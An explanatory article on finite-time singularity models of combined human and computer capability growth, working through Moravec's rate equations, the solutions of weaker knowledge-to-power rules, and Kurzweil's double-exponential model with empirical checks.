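# Finite-time singularity models of combined human and computer capability growth

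## Growth equations and the idea of a finite-time singularity

Finite-time singularity models of capability growth use a few equations to describe a feedback loop. People and computers produce knowledge, the knowledge makes computers faster, and the faster computers produce more knowledge. Under some assumptions, the solution grows past every finite level before a definite date, called a finite-time singularity. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote a well-known example in 1999. Economists and AI forecasters have since built related models to study how fast AI might improve once it does much of the research.

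The equations reach infinity at a finite date, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. Users of the models typically expect them to stop matching reality before that date, and value them for describing growth well until they do.

### Three rate equations

A rate equation (or differential equation) gives the speed at which a quantity changes in terms of its current size. If x is the quantity and t is time, this speed is written dx/dt. For the equations here, a rule of the form dx/dt = f(x) and a starting value determine the whole later course of x. In the textbook example of an animal population, twice as many animals have twice as many births and deaths, so dx/dt = kx, where k is the birth rate minus the death rate.

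Choosing convenient units removes constants like k from simple equations, which makes the algebra easier to follow. Moravec does this throughout. As a result, "t = 1" might mean a year or a century, and the equations can't give a calendar date until someone measures the constants.

Three equations cover most of what a reader needs, each starting here from x = 1 at t = 0.

The first equation is dx/dt = 1. Here x grows at a constant speed, so the solution is the straight line x = 1 + t. A fixed group of people adding to a stock of knowledge at a steady pace would produce this curve.

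In the second, dx/dt = x, the speed is proportional to the amount. The solution is the exponential x = e^t, where e is about 2.718.

The third equation is dx/dt = x². Doubling x now quadruples the speed. The equation is easiest to solve by following the reciprocal, 1/x. By the chain rule, 1/x changes at the rate -(1/x²) · dx/dt, which equals -1 because dx/dt = x². So the reciprocal starts at 1 and falls in a straight line, reaching zero at t = 1. Therefore x = 1/(1 - t), a hyperbola, and x passes every finite number as t approaches 1.

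| t | dx/dt = 1 | dx/dt = x | dx/dt = x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1.999 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.72 | no value |
| 10 | 11 | 22,026 | no value |

Halfway to the singularity, the hyperbola is only about a fifth above the exponential, and someone with noisy measurements could easily confuse the two. Nearly all of the difference appears close to the singularity. Past t = 1, the formula 1/(1 - t) gives negative values, which cannot represent an amount, so the solution ends at t = 1.

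It is a little odd that a change as small as replacing x with x² can produce a finite-time singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) admits he was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough.

Hyperbolas were fitted to world population before anyone applied them to computers. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists several attempts. The most famous is a 1960 article in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, whose title gave the date of doomsday as Friday, 13 November 2026. Population stopped following the curve around 1970, after a long period of good fit. This is roughly what one should expect of a model with a singularity, which can be useful over a range but is certain to fail at some point before the singularity.

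### Doubling times

The three curves also differ in how long x takes to double. On the straight line, the first doubling takes 1 unit of time, the next takes 2, and the next takes 4. On the exponential, every doubling takes about 0.69 units. On the hyperbola, the first doubling takes half a unit, the next takes a quarter, and the next takes an eighth.

Moore's law, the observation that the computing power a given sum buys doubles at regular intervals, is a familiar example of exponential growth. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), puts the growth at about 1.5 times a year over six decades, or a doubling roughly every 20 months. Exponential growth is easier to handle through the natural logarithm, log x, which is the power to which e must be raised to give x. Each doubling of x adds about 0.69 to log x, so plotting log x against time gives a straight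 line.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff argued in 1985 that Moore's law would speed up if computers did the work that keeps it going. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this the "speed explosion" and quotes a compact version of the argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. The argument assumes that designing a chip twice as fast always takes two years of work, as the designers experience it, and that machines as able as human designers take over the job. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run at double speed, so their next two years of work take one calendar year. The next doublings take six months, three months, and so on.

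Infinitely many doublings sounds like something that must take forever. It doesn't, because the sum

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...

never exceeds 4. After the first term 2 years remain until year 4, after the second 1 year remains, after the third half a year. Each doubling uses up exactly half of the time that was left. Every doubling in the endless list therefore finishes before year 4, and no finite speed survives to that date.

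This is the third equation in another form. The speed is 1 at the start, 2 at year 2, 4 at year 3 and 8 at year 3.5, and these points all lie on the hyperbola 4/(4 - t).

The arithmetic is correct, so any objection has to be to the premises. The main premise is that every doubling takes the same two years of work. If each doubling instead needed twice as much work as the last, the doubled speed would only offset the extra work, and each doubling would still take two calendar years, as in ordinary Moore's law. Another premise is that only the designers' thinking speed limits how soon the next chip is ready, with no waiting for factories or experiments.

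Chalmers distinguishes the speed explosion from an *intelligence* explosion, in which each generation of machines is more intelligent than its makers. Either could happen without the other, but they also combine easily. If each round yields a machine twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within the same four years. The finite date comes from halving the time per round and hardly depends on the 10% figure.

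### Faster than exponential, with no singularity

Doubling times can keep shrinking without leading to a finite-time singularity. In Ord's example, a measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third, and so on. Its size after t months is roughly e^(0.05t²), which is finite for every t.

After one year the measure has risen about 1,300-fold, and after two years about three trillion-fold. The doubling time also shrinks toward zero. The first doubling takes 3.7 months, and the hundredth takes less than six days. Yet the formula gives a finite number for every t, because the doubling times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite. Setting the formula equal to 2^n shows that the nth doubling finishes after about 3.7 × √n months, which grows without limit as n increases.

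Growth is superexponential when it eventually overtakes every exponential, including those with a very large k. Ord's example and the hyperbola are both superexponential, but only the hyperbola has a singularity. The double exponential, exp(exp(t)), is also superexponential without a singularity. It is about 1,600 at t = 2 and over 500 million at t = 3, and it remains finite at every later date.

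People conflate faster-than-exponential growth with a finite-time singularity partly because economists usually write the rate of increase of x as kx^r and debate the value of r. In that family of equations, growth is exponential or slower when r is at most 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date when r is above 1, so all faster-than-exponential growth ends in a singularity. Other rate equations produce growth that is faster than exponential but remains finite at every date. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) makes the same distinction and uses "singularity" only for capability that diverges in finite time.

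If a laboratory's monthly growth rate rose from 10% to 20% to 30%, that would be evidence of superexponential growth but not yet of a singularity.

### Where the idea came from

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the idea of the feedback loop. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote of an "explosion" in which people set a good enough machine to designing a better one. The version usually cited is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

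The passage doesn't specify how fast ability grows in Good's loop. If every generation takes the same time, ability grows linearly when each generation adds the same amount and exponentially when each adds the same percentage. It reaches infinity at a finite date only under further assumptions, such as Solomonoff's halving times.

According to Chalmers, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge first used the word "singularity" for this in a 1983 opinion piece. The term spread through his essay for a NASA symposium in March 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and Vinge added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He also quoted Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of an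 earlier conversation with John von Neumann, which used the word in discussing ever-accelerating progress. Vinge understood von Neumann to mean ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

Vinge's essay contains no equations, but it says that smarter entities would create still smarter ones "on a still-shorter time scale". Sandberg suggests reading this as exponential growth in which new technology shortens the doubling time, and notes that such growth may or may not have a singularity, depending on how the doubling time shrinks. Vinge called the event "an exponential runaway", but strictly exponential growth never becomes infinite in finite time.

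Moravec supplied the missing mathematics in two short notes, dated February 1999 and October 2003, and discussed the equations with Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The earlier note, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), assumes that humans and computers both add to knowledge and that this knowledge makes the computers faster.

### What "singularity" means

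By the time Sandberg surveyed the literature, the word had collected at least nine meanings.

| Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and society changes with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of better technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
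| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than human ones appear |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over |
| Complexity disaster | Rising interconnection brings higher payoffs and more instability, until a crisis |
| Inflexion point | Growth on an S-shaped curve turns from speeding up to slowing down |
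| Infinite progress | The rate of progress goes to infinity in finite time |

Only the last row describes a singularity in the mathematical sense, and Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible as a description of the world. He files Vinge under the prediction horizon, Good under the intelligence explosion and Kurzweil under accelerating change, none of which requires a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. He also gives an example without acceleration, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises along a straight line from far below. When machines overtake humans, people who had paid little attention to them while they were well below human level would experience a sudden upheaval.

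The inflexion point is nearly the opposite of infinite progress, since it marks the moment at which growth begins to slow.

Kurzweil, who did the most to popularize the term "singularity", rejected the idea of a mathematical singularity and preferred a double exponential. Ord quotes him from his exchange with Moravec and Vinge, where he doubted that one could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

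Chalmers divides the usage into three broader senses. In the loose sense, a singularity is rapid change with unpredictable consequences. In the moderate sense, which he adopts, it is Good's intelligence explosion, and in the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Genewein and colleagues observe that people now use "Singularity" for any rapid take-off of AI, even where the growth has no mathematical singularity.

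The loose usage leads to two opposite errors. Sandberg complains that some critics assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. The other error is to treat a blow-up date from an equation as a forecast of Vinge's event, although the equation contains nothing about superhuman minds or the limits of prediction. Moravec combines the two senses in notes whose titles name Vinge's event and whose text calculates when a curve becomes infinite.

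## Moravec's equations for humans, computers and both together

Moravec's 1999 note describes the loop between knowledge and computers with rate equations. These suit the problem better than a single formula such as V = e^(Vt), where V is computing power and t is time, and the way that formula fails shows why.

In convenient units, ordinary Moore's law is V = exp(t), where V is computing power and t is time. Adding a V to the exponent gives V = exp(Vt), which makes progress faster when computers are faster. Taking the logarithm of both sides and dividing by V gives the date at which computing power reaches a given level, t = log(V)/V. Computing power is 1 at t = 0, reaches 2 at t = 0.347, and reaches e at t = 1/e, or about 0.368. But for V = 4 the date is 0.347 again, and for V = 10 it is 0.230.

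The curve climbs until it is vertical at t = 1/e, then folds back toward earlier dates. Each date between t = 0 and the fold has two values of V, and dates after the fold have none. This isn't a finite-time singularity, because V is only 2.718 at the fold.

The problem comes from multiplying V by all of t. If computers double in speed, the formula applies the new speed to the whole period since t = 0, including the time when they were slower. It should instead add up the speed at each moment, as a rate equation does. Replacing Vt with the running total of V gives the second of the three equations in the 1999 note.

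### Knowledge and computing power

Moravec's *Supplemental commentary for ROBOT*, a page of links for readers of his book, lists the 1999 note beside Vinge's essay under "Accelerating Progress". By 2003, Moravec considered the note's equations "more confusing" than his newer ones. But the newer equations track a single growing quantity with no separate human term, so only the older note describes computers gradually overtaking people.

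The note has two quantities. W is "world knowledge", which here means knowledge of how to build computers, and V is computing power, covering both speed and memory. Moravec assumes that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power:

V = exp(W)

Whatever the value of W, adding 1 to it multiplies V by 2.718, and adding 0.69 doubles V. Moravec called this assumption "surely too optimistic", but all three cases below use it.

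By the chain rule, dV/dt = V · dW/dt, so the proportional growth rate of computing power, V, equals the rate at which knowledge, W, increases. Computing power therefore grows exponentially if knowledge grows at a constant rate, and faster than exponentially if knowledge growth speeds up.

### Humans alone

In the first case, a roughly constant number of people work at a steady pace without help from computers:

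dW/dt = 1

The solution is W = t, so V = exp(t), which Moravec identifies as a regular Moore's law. Knowledge grows linearly, and computing power doubles every 0.69 units of time. There is no feedback, because V does not appear on the right-hand side. In this model, a steady supply of new ideas is enough to sustain decades of exponential growth in computing power.

Setting the human rate to 1 also defines the unit of time as how long people alone take to multiply computing power by e (about 2.718).

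### Computers alone

The second case replaces the people with computers, which add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed:

dW/dt = V = exp(W)

Since dV/dt = V · dW/dt, computing power now follows dV/dt = V², the equation of the hyperbola. As before, the reciprocal 1/V falls in a straight line at a rate of 1, and V becomes infinite when it reaches zero. Moravec calls that moment t = 0, which makes all earlier times negative. Then 1/V = -t, and

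V = -1/t and W = log(-1/t)

Computing power reaches 0.01 at t = -100, 0.1 at t = -10, 1 at t = -1 and 10 at t = -0.1. The first tenfold increase takes 90 units of time, the second takes 9 and the third takes 0.9. Each adds 2.3 units to W.

Moravec remarks that W and V rise very slowly at first, could be mistaken for exponential growth around t = -1, and have a "glorious singularity" at t = 0. At t = -1, V grows at a rate of 1, which matches Moore's law in these units.

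This case describes the past poorly because computing power grows too slowly at first. Slow computers produce little knowledge, so they stay slow for a very long time. At t = -100, computing power grows by only about 1% per unit of time, whereas people working alone would multiply it by 2.718 in the same period.

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, gives a close relative of this equation. He sets dW/dt = C^W, where C is a constant above 1. Starting from W = 0 at t = 0, the solution is

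W = (1/log C) · log(1/(1 - t · log C))

which has a singularity at t = 1/log C. If C is 2, the singularity comes at t = 1.44, and if C is 10, it comes at t = 0.43. Choosing C = e gives Moravec's curve exactly, except that the singularity falls at t = 1 instead of t = 0.

Kurzweil describes the early part of the curve as slow logarithmic growth, which can mislead because the logarithm of elapsed time rises more and more slowly. These solutions use the logarithm of one divided by the time remaining until the singularity, which rises more and more quickly.

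### Humans and computers together

The third case, which Moravec thought the most realistic, has people working at their steady pace while growing computing power gradually overtakes them. There was already some reason to include a contribution from machines. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, described how workstations replaced the drafting boards of chip and computer designers during the 1980s, and how designers automated more and more of the steps. The combined equation is

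dW/dt = 1 + V = 1 + exp(W)

In the sum 1 + V, the 1 is the human term and V is the machine term. The programmer Hal Finney explained this sum in *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999) as a constant rate from when only people were involved, plus a term proportional to V once computers join in. Adding the two terms also assumes that humans and computers can each make progress without the other.

Following the reciprocal of V works here too. That reciprocal is exp(-W), and it now changes at the rate

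-exp(-W) · (1 + exp(W)) = -(exp(-W) + 1)

The quantity 1 + exp(-W) therefore shrinks at a rate equal to its own size, which is exponential decay. It falls to 1 when exp(-W) reaches zero, and this is when V becomes infinite. With that moment again at t = 0, 1 + exp(-W) = exp(-t). Rearranging gives Moravec's solution:

V = 1/(exp(-t) - 1) and W = log(1/(exp(-t) - 1))

Written as equations for V alone, the three cases are easy to compare.

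| Who adds to knowledge | dW/dt | dV/dt | V | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | V | exp(t) | None |
| Computers | V | V² | -1/t | t = 0 |
| Both | 1 + V | V + V² | 1/(exp(-t) - 1) | t = 0 |

The combined case behaves like humans alone when V is far below 1, because V² is then much smaller than V, and like computers alone when V is far above 1, because V² is then much larger.

### From a straight line to a singularity

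The combined solution is easier to read in another form. Since exp(-t) - 1 equals exp(-t) · (1 - exp(t)),

W = t - log(1 - exp(t))

The first part, t, is the straight line that people alone would have produced. The second part, -log(1 - exp(t)), is always positive before the singularity, and it is everything that computers have added so far. (Adding up the machine term V from the distant past to time t gives exactly this expression.)

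| t | Machine part of W | W | V | Growth rate of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -5 | 0.007 | -4.99 | 0.0068 | 1.007 |
| -3 | 0.051 | -2.95 | 0.052 | 1.05 |
| -2 | 0.145 | -1.85 | 0.157 | 1.16 |
| -1 | 0.459 | -0.54 | 0.582 | 1.58 |
| -0.69 | 0.693 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| -0.1 | 2.35 | 2.25 | 9.51 | 10.5 |
| -0.01 | 4.61 | 4.60 | 99.5 | 100.5 |

Until about t = -3, knowledge follows the straight line closely and computing power follows Moore's law. At t = -3, W is 0.05 above the line, and V is about 5% above the level people alone would have reached.

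Then W begins to bend upward. While exp(t) is small, the machine part, -log(1 - exp(t)), is nearly equal to exp(t), so the bend starts as an exponential added to the straight line. At t = -3 the machine part is 0.051 and exp(t) is 0.050. By t = -1 the machine part is clearly larger, at 0.46 compared with 0.37. Moravec writes that W curves up like an exponential around t = -1, and Sandberg also calls it roughly exponential there.

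Computing power, V, grows exponentially at first, while knowledge, W, is still growing linearly. By t = -1, V is already growing 58% faster than Moore's law, and its growth rate is rising quickly. So V stops looking exponential at about the time W starts to.

Close to t = 0, 1 - exp(t) is nearly equal to -t, and the solution approaches W = log(-1/t), the computers-only case. Each time the remaining time shrinks to a tenth of its previous value, W increases by about 2.3 and V grows about tenfold. People still contribute, but they make almost no difference to the curve. At t = -0.01, computing power is 99.5, compared with 100 for computers alone.

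### Why t and W are negative

None of the three rate equations contains t on its right-hand side, so shifting a solution earlier or later gives another valid solution, and t = 0 can be placed at any moment. Moravec places it at the singularity to keep the formulas short. In the combined case, t = -2 means that two units of time remain before the singularity. Setting t = 0 at the present day instead would add a constant to every formula.

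Negative knowledge is also a matter of labelling. W enters the model through V = exp(W), so W = 0 is the point where V = 1. In the combined equation, this is the level at which computers add to knowledge as fast as people do. Zero is therefore a reference point, like 0 °C, and not an absence of knowledge. A negative W means that computers still add to knowledge more slowly than people do. Moving the zero of W would multiply V by a constant, which a change in the units of V would cancel out.

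### The machine share

Moravec's note gives the solution and describes its shape, but a little more algebra also gives the date at which computers take over. Let the machine share, s, be the part of current knowledge growth that comes from computers:

s = V/(1 + V)

Putting in the solution for V gives

s = exp(t)

The share grows exactly exponentially, even though V does not, until it reaches 100% at the singularity. V grows at the rate 1 + V, while the total, 1 + V, grows at the rate V, so their ratio grows at a constant rate of 1, the same as in the humans-only Moore's law.

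The growth rate of V also has a simple form. It equals 1 + V, and since the human share is 1 - s = 1/(1 + V),

growth rate of V = 1/(1 - s)

in units where the humans-only rate is 1. If people contribute half of the new knowledge, computing power grows twice as fast as it would with people alone. If they contribute a tenth, it grows ten times as fast. When s is 10%, the increase in speed is only about 11%, which would be hard to notice in noisy data.

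The machine term equals the human term at t = -0.69, one humans-only doubling time before the singularity. People working alone would have reached the same computing power, V = 1, at t = 0, when the combined curve becomes infinite. Up to parity, then, the computers' help has brought progress forward by just one doubling time.

### An example in years

To turn these results into years, put the constants back. Suppose people add to knowledge at the rate h, computers add to it at the rate mV, and each unit of knowledge raises log V by k. The ratio of the machine term to the human term, r = mV/h, then follows

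dr/dt = g · r(1 + r)

where g = kh is the growth rate of computing power with people alone. This is the equation dV/dt = V + V² with a different unit of time. The three constants matter only through g, and the time left depends on just two numbers, the humans-only doubling time and the current machine share:

time left = doubling time × log₂(1/s)

Here log₂(1/s) is the number of times that the share must double to reach 100%.

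Two years is a reasonable round figure for the doubling time. Moravec estimates that the computation available at a given cost rose a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, or about 20 doublings in 40 years, when designers had far less help from computers than they did later. With a two-year doubling time, the combined equation gives the following course.

| Machine share | Time before the singularity | Doubling time of V at the current pace | Everything computers have added so far, as human work |
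|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.3 years | 23.8 months | 11 days |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 21.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 25% | 4 years | 18 months | 10 months |
| 50% | 2 years | 12 months | 2 years |
| 75% | 10 months | 6 months | 4 years |
| 90% | 3.6 months | 2.4 months | 6.6 years |
| 99% | 11 days | 1 week | 13.3 years |

The last column gives the machine part of W as the time people alone would need to produce the same knowledge. At parity, computers are doing half of the work, but their total contribution so far equals only two years of human effort.

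These times scale with the doubling time. If people alone would double computing power every 18 months, parity comes 18 months before the singularity and a 1% share about 10 years before it. The predicted date is not very sensitive to errors in the share. With a two-year doubling time, the singularity is 13.3 years away if the share is 1% and 11.3 years away if it is 2%. Overestimating the share tenfold makes the date 6.6 years too early.

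The machine share cannot be inferred from a shorter doubling time alone. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, puts the doubling time at two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s and one year by the late 1990s. If computers had caused all of the speed-up, their share would have been 25% in the 1980s and 50% in the late 1990s, with a singularity around the year 2000. But the computer industry also grew enormously in those decades, so the human contribution was not constant.

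In this model, human work determines how soon computers become useful researchers but has little effect after that. Suppose all the people in the example stop work when the machine share is 1%. The computers-only equation then applies, and the singularity is 286 years away instead of 13.3. If people stop at parity, it is 2.9 years away instead of 2. If they stop when the machine share is 90%, it is 3.8 months away instead of 3.6.

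One second before the singularity, computing power V is about 91 million times its level at parity, having doubled more than 26 times in two years. Knowledge W has risen by only 18.3 since parity, about as much as people working alone would add in 53 years. Most of the explosion therefore comes from the assumption that V = exp(W).

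## How knowledge turns into computing power

Moravec arrived at V = exp(W) by counting innovations. A sorting algorithm might get the same result with half the computation, a simpler processor design such as RISC might get twice the computation from the same number of logic gates, and a circuit technology such as CMOS might fit twice as many gates into the same space. A computer with all three is eight times as powerful as one with none. If W measures the accumulated innovations, and each doubling adds 0.69 to it, then computing power is exp(W).

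Steady human effort produces Moore's law only under a rule of this kind. If V = W, effort would have to grow exponentially, and if V = exp(sqrt(W)), it would have to grow linearly. Effort did grow, so we can't tell from Moore's law which rule is right.

### Whether innovations multiply

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the multiplication directly on small language models. The counterpart of V here is the efficiency of training computation. They started from a modern Transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, put back one older component at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. For example, a newer activation function reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44.

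The separate gains did not multiply. The individual factors for four changes made since the first Transformers multiply to 3.55, but together the changes saved only a factor of 1.33. For the whole step from an LSTM, an older kind of network, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that swapping one part at a time exaggerates what each part contributed, because an old part can do worse in a new system than it did in its original one, as a Model T engine would in a modern car.

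On a logarithmic scale, the combined gain was about two thirds of the predicted one in the LSTM comparison and less than a quarter in the other. A constant shortfall would only change the units in V = exp(W). With V = exp(0.67W), for example, the singularity comes somewhat later and is otherwise the same. The rule would be seriously undermined if the shortfall kept growing as innovations accumulated, but two comparisons are too few to show whether it does.

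The same experiments also show an opposite effect, in which some knowledge is worth more to someone with a bigger computer. The 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM applies at a loose accuracy target. At a stricter target, which takes more computation to reach, the gain was 29-fold, and extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gives a gain of several hundredfold from the switch to Transformers. In Moravec's sorting example, sorting N items in about N log N steps instead of N² saves a factor of about 100 on a thousand items and 50,000 on a million. V = exp(W) leaves this effect out, and including it would make growth faster.

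Moravec had doubts about the rule, so he tried weaker ones. He pointed out that a new discovery often "steps on the toes of other knowledge", so that older ideas become useless or count for less. For instance, clever ways of wiring vacuum tubes lost most of their value once computers had transistors. He also suspected that searching a growing body of knowledge would take more and more computation.

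### How long the weaker rules take

Moravec kept dW/dt = 1 + V and made V grow more slowly with W. He reported that the singularity survives for V = exp(sqrt(W)) and V = exp(W^(1/4)), and that it disappears for V = W. He did not give dates for the first two, but they follow from a short calculation. Adding a small amount of knowledge dW takes a time dW/(1 + V). The total time from W = 0 to infinite knowledge is therefore

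T = integral of dW/(1 + V(W)), from W = 0 to infinity

The model has a singularity at time T if T is finite, and none if T is infinite. Ord uses the same integral as a general criterion for rate equations, and we call it the blow-up test.

For V = exp(W), the integral is log 2, the same 0.69 that separated parity from the singularity before. For V = exp(sqrt(W)), writing u for sqrt(W) turns it into twice the integral of u/(1 + exp(u)), which comes to π²/6. For a power of knowledge, V = W^p with p above 1, the answer is

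T = (π/p)/sin(π/p)

| V | Exact T | Time from W = 0 | Time from V = 1 | Knowledge needed for V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(W) | log 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| exp(sqrt(W)) | π²/6 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 48 |
| exp(W^(1/4)) | 7π⁴/30 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 2,277 |
| W² | π/2 | 1.57 | 0.79 | 32 |
| W^1.5 | 4π/(3√3) | 2.42 | 1.67 | 100 |
| W^1.1 | (π/1.1)/sin(π/1.1) | 10.1 | 9.4 | 534 |
| W | infinite | never | never | 1,000 |

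Times measured from W = 0 are not quite comparable between the two families. At W = 0, the exponential rules already have V = 1, so computers contribute as much as people, while the power rules have V = 0, so people do the early work alone. Starting every model at parity, V = 1, removes this difference. W² then takes half as long as exp(sqrt(W)), although the two take nearly the same time from W = 0.

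The singularity survives so much weakening because it still occurs if each doubling of V takes a fixed percentage less time than the last, even a small one. Once computers do nearly all the work, each doubling of V doubles the speed at which knowledge accumulates, but it may also need more knowledge than the last. With V = W, each doubling needs exactly twice as much knowledge as the one before, so the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. With V = W^1.1, each doubling needs only 88% more knowledge, so it takes about 6% less time than the one before, and the times form a geometric series with a finite sum.

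With V = exp(sqrt(W)), the first doubling of computer speed after parity needs 0.48 units of knowledge and the tenth needs 9.1. The tenth doubling takes 19 times as much knowledge as the first, but computers are already 512 times faster when it begins.

A proof that a model has a singularity can be almost irrelevant to the model's behavior for a very long time. The rule V = exp(W^(1/4)) eventually outgrows every power of W, but it lies below V = W for all W between about 4 and 5,500. Time here is measured in units of how long people alone need to add 1 to W. If both models start at W = 0, then at t = 22 the V = W model, which never has a singularity, has a computing power of 3.6 billion. The exp(W^(1/4)) model has just under 5,000, yet it reaches its singularity 0.73 units later. Anyone comparing the two at t = 22 would pick the wrong one as the explosive model. If a tenth root replaces the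 fourth root, the singularity still exists, but it comes after 3.6 million units.

### Powers of knowledge

Moravec derived V = W² by assuming that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, so that total computing power is the product of the two. The equation dW/dt = 1 + W² has the solution W = tan(t), which first becomes infinite at t = π/2. Finney doubted the model's other assumption, that knowledge can keep growing at a rate proportional to total computing power as more machines need coordinating.

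The formula for T shows that every power p above 1 gives a singularity. As p approaches 1, T grows roughly as 1/(p - 1), so it is about 10 for p = 1.1 and 100 for p = 1.01. In 1999 Moravec knew only that the singularity starts to appear somewhere between the powers 1 and 2, a range he called "analytically hard to deal with".

This makes the date extremely sensitive to p when p is near 1, where a recent estimate falls. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates a present-day counterpart of p, the number of times AI's research output per unit of compute doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. The estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In Moravec's equation, 1.07 would give a singularity at t = 14.4, 2.52 would give one at t = 1.3, and 0.45 would give none.

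### Kurzweil's model with spending on computers

Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, began from the rule at the bottom of the table. Doubling the knowledge of how to build computers only doubles their power, so V = c₁W, where V is now calculations per second per unit of cost. Knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, so dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give

dW/dt = c₁c₂W

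and both W and V grow exponentially, as in an ordinary Moore's law. The model has no human term, but adding a constant one would not change this conclusion.

It's a little surprising that Kurzweil chose this rule, because he accepted Moravec's reason for the other one. He called the linear rule "conservative", since independent innovations multiply one another's effects, and even used CMOS as one of his examples. The two models differ less over V than they seem to. Moravec's W can be replaced by K = exp(W), so that computing power is proportional to knowledge, exactly as Kurzweil wanted. The combined equation then becomes

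dK/dt = K(1 + V)

In this form, researchers who know twice as much learn twice as much in a day with the same computers. In Kurzweil's model, new knowledge depends on computing power alone. The two models therefore differ mainly in whether a given amount of research effort adds a fixed amount to K or a fixed percentage. The statement that doubling knowledge doubles computing power is consistent with both assumptions.

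A plain exponential was too slow for Kurzweil's data. He had plotted 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century and found that the speed available for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. To explain the acceleration, he added a third quantity, N, the resources that people spend on computation. N grows exponentially for reasons outside the model, N = c₃exp(c₄t), and knowledge grows in proportion to the total computation that these resources buy:

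dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃ · exp(c₄t) · W

The growth rate of W is now itself growing exponentially, and the solution is a true double exponential, finite at every date:

W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) · exp(c₄t))

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives this solution correctly. The 2001 essay instead prints an exponential raised to a power proportional to t, which simplifies to exp(ct²), a curve whose growth rate rises only linearly. Sandberg makes the same error. The two curves differ greatly in the long run, but neither has a singularity.

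Kurzweil's own fit to the data can be used to check N. In the fitted curve, the base-10 logarithm of calculations per second per $1,000 is 6 × 3.4^x - 11, where x is the number of centuries since 1900. The doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000, so the growth rate rises 3.4-fold. The model makes the growth rate proportional to N, so spending on computation should also have risen only 3.4-fold over the century. It actually rose from the cost of some census and accounting machines to about a trillion dollars a year, by Kurzweil's 2005 figure. The double exponential may still describe the data well, but rising expenditure cannot explain it in the way the equations assume. Most of the additional spending must have offset something the model omits.

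It is also unclear why N should be independent of W. More people buy computers as the machines improve, and a richer economy can afford more of them. In Moravec's V = W², the number of computers already grew with knowledge. Sandberg raises this objection to Kurzweil's model and argues that any positive feedback from W to N would bring back a finite-time singularity.

This is right for most kinds of feedback, but not all. If N is proportional to W, then dW/dt is proportional to W², and the solution is a hyperbola. Even if N grows only as W^0.1, dW/dt grows as W^1.1, which in convenient units and starting from W = 1 gives a singularity at t = 10. But if N grows only as log W, then dW/dt is proportional to W log W, and the solution is again a double exponential, which stays finite. Kurzweil's conclusion therefore allows spending to depend on knowledge, but only if the dependence is weaker than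 every positive power of W.

### The chess argument

Kurzweil had another objection, to the machine term rather than to V = exp(W). He argued that exponential increases in computation produce only linear improvements in chess play. If knowledge behaves like skill at chess, computers that are ten times faster do not produce knowledge ten times as fast.

The evidence for the chess part is good. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Ten times more computing power went with a gain of 242 points in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing skill, and differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. They found the same pattern in Go (246 points), three-day weather forecasts (a third of a degree) and predictions of how proteins fold (6.7 points out of 100).

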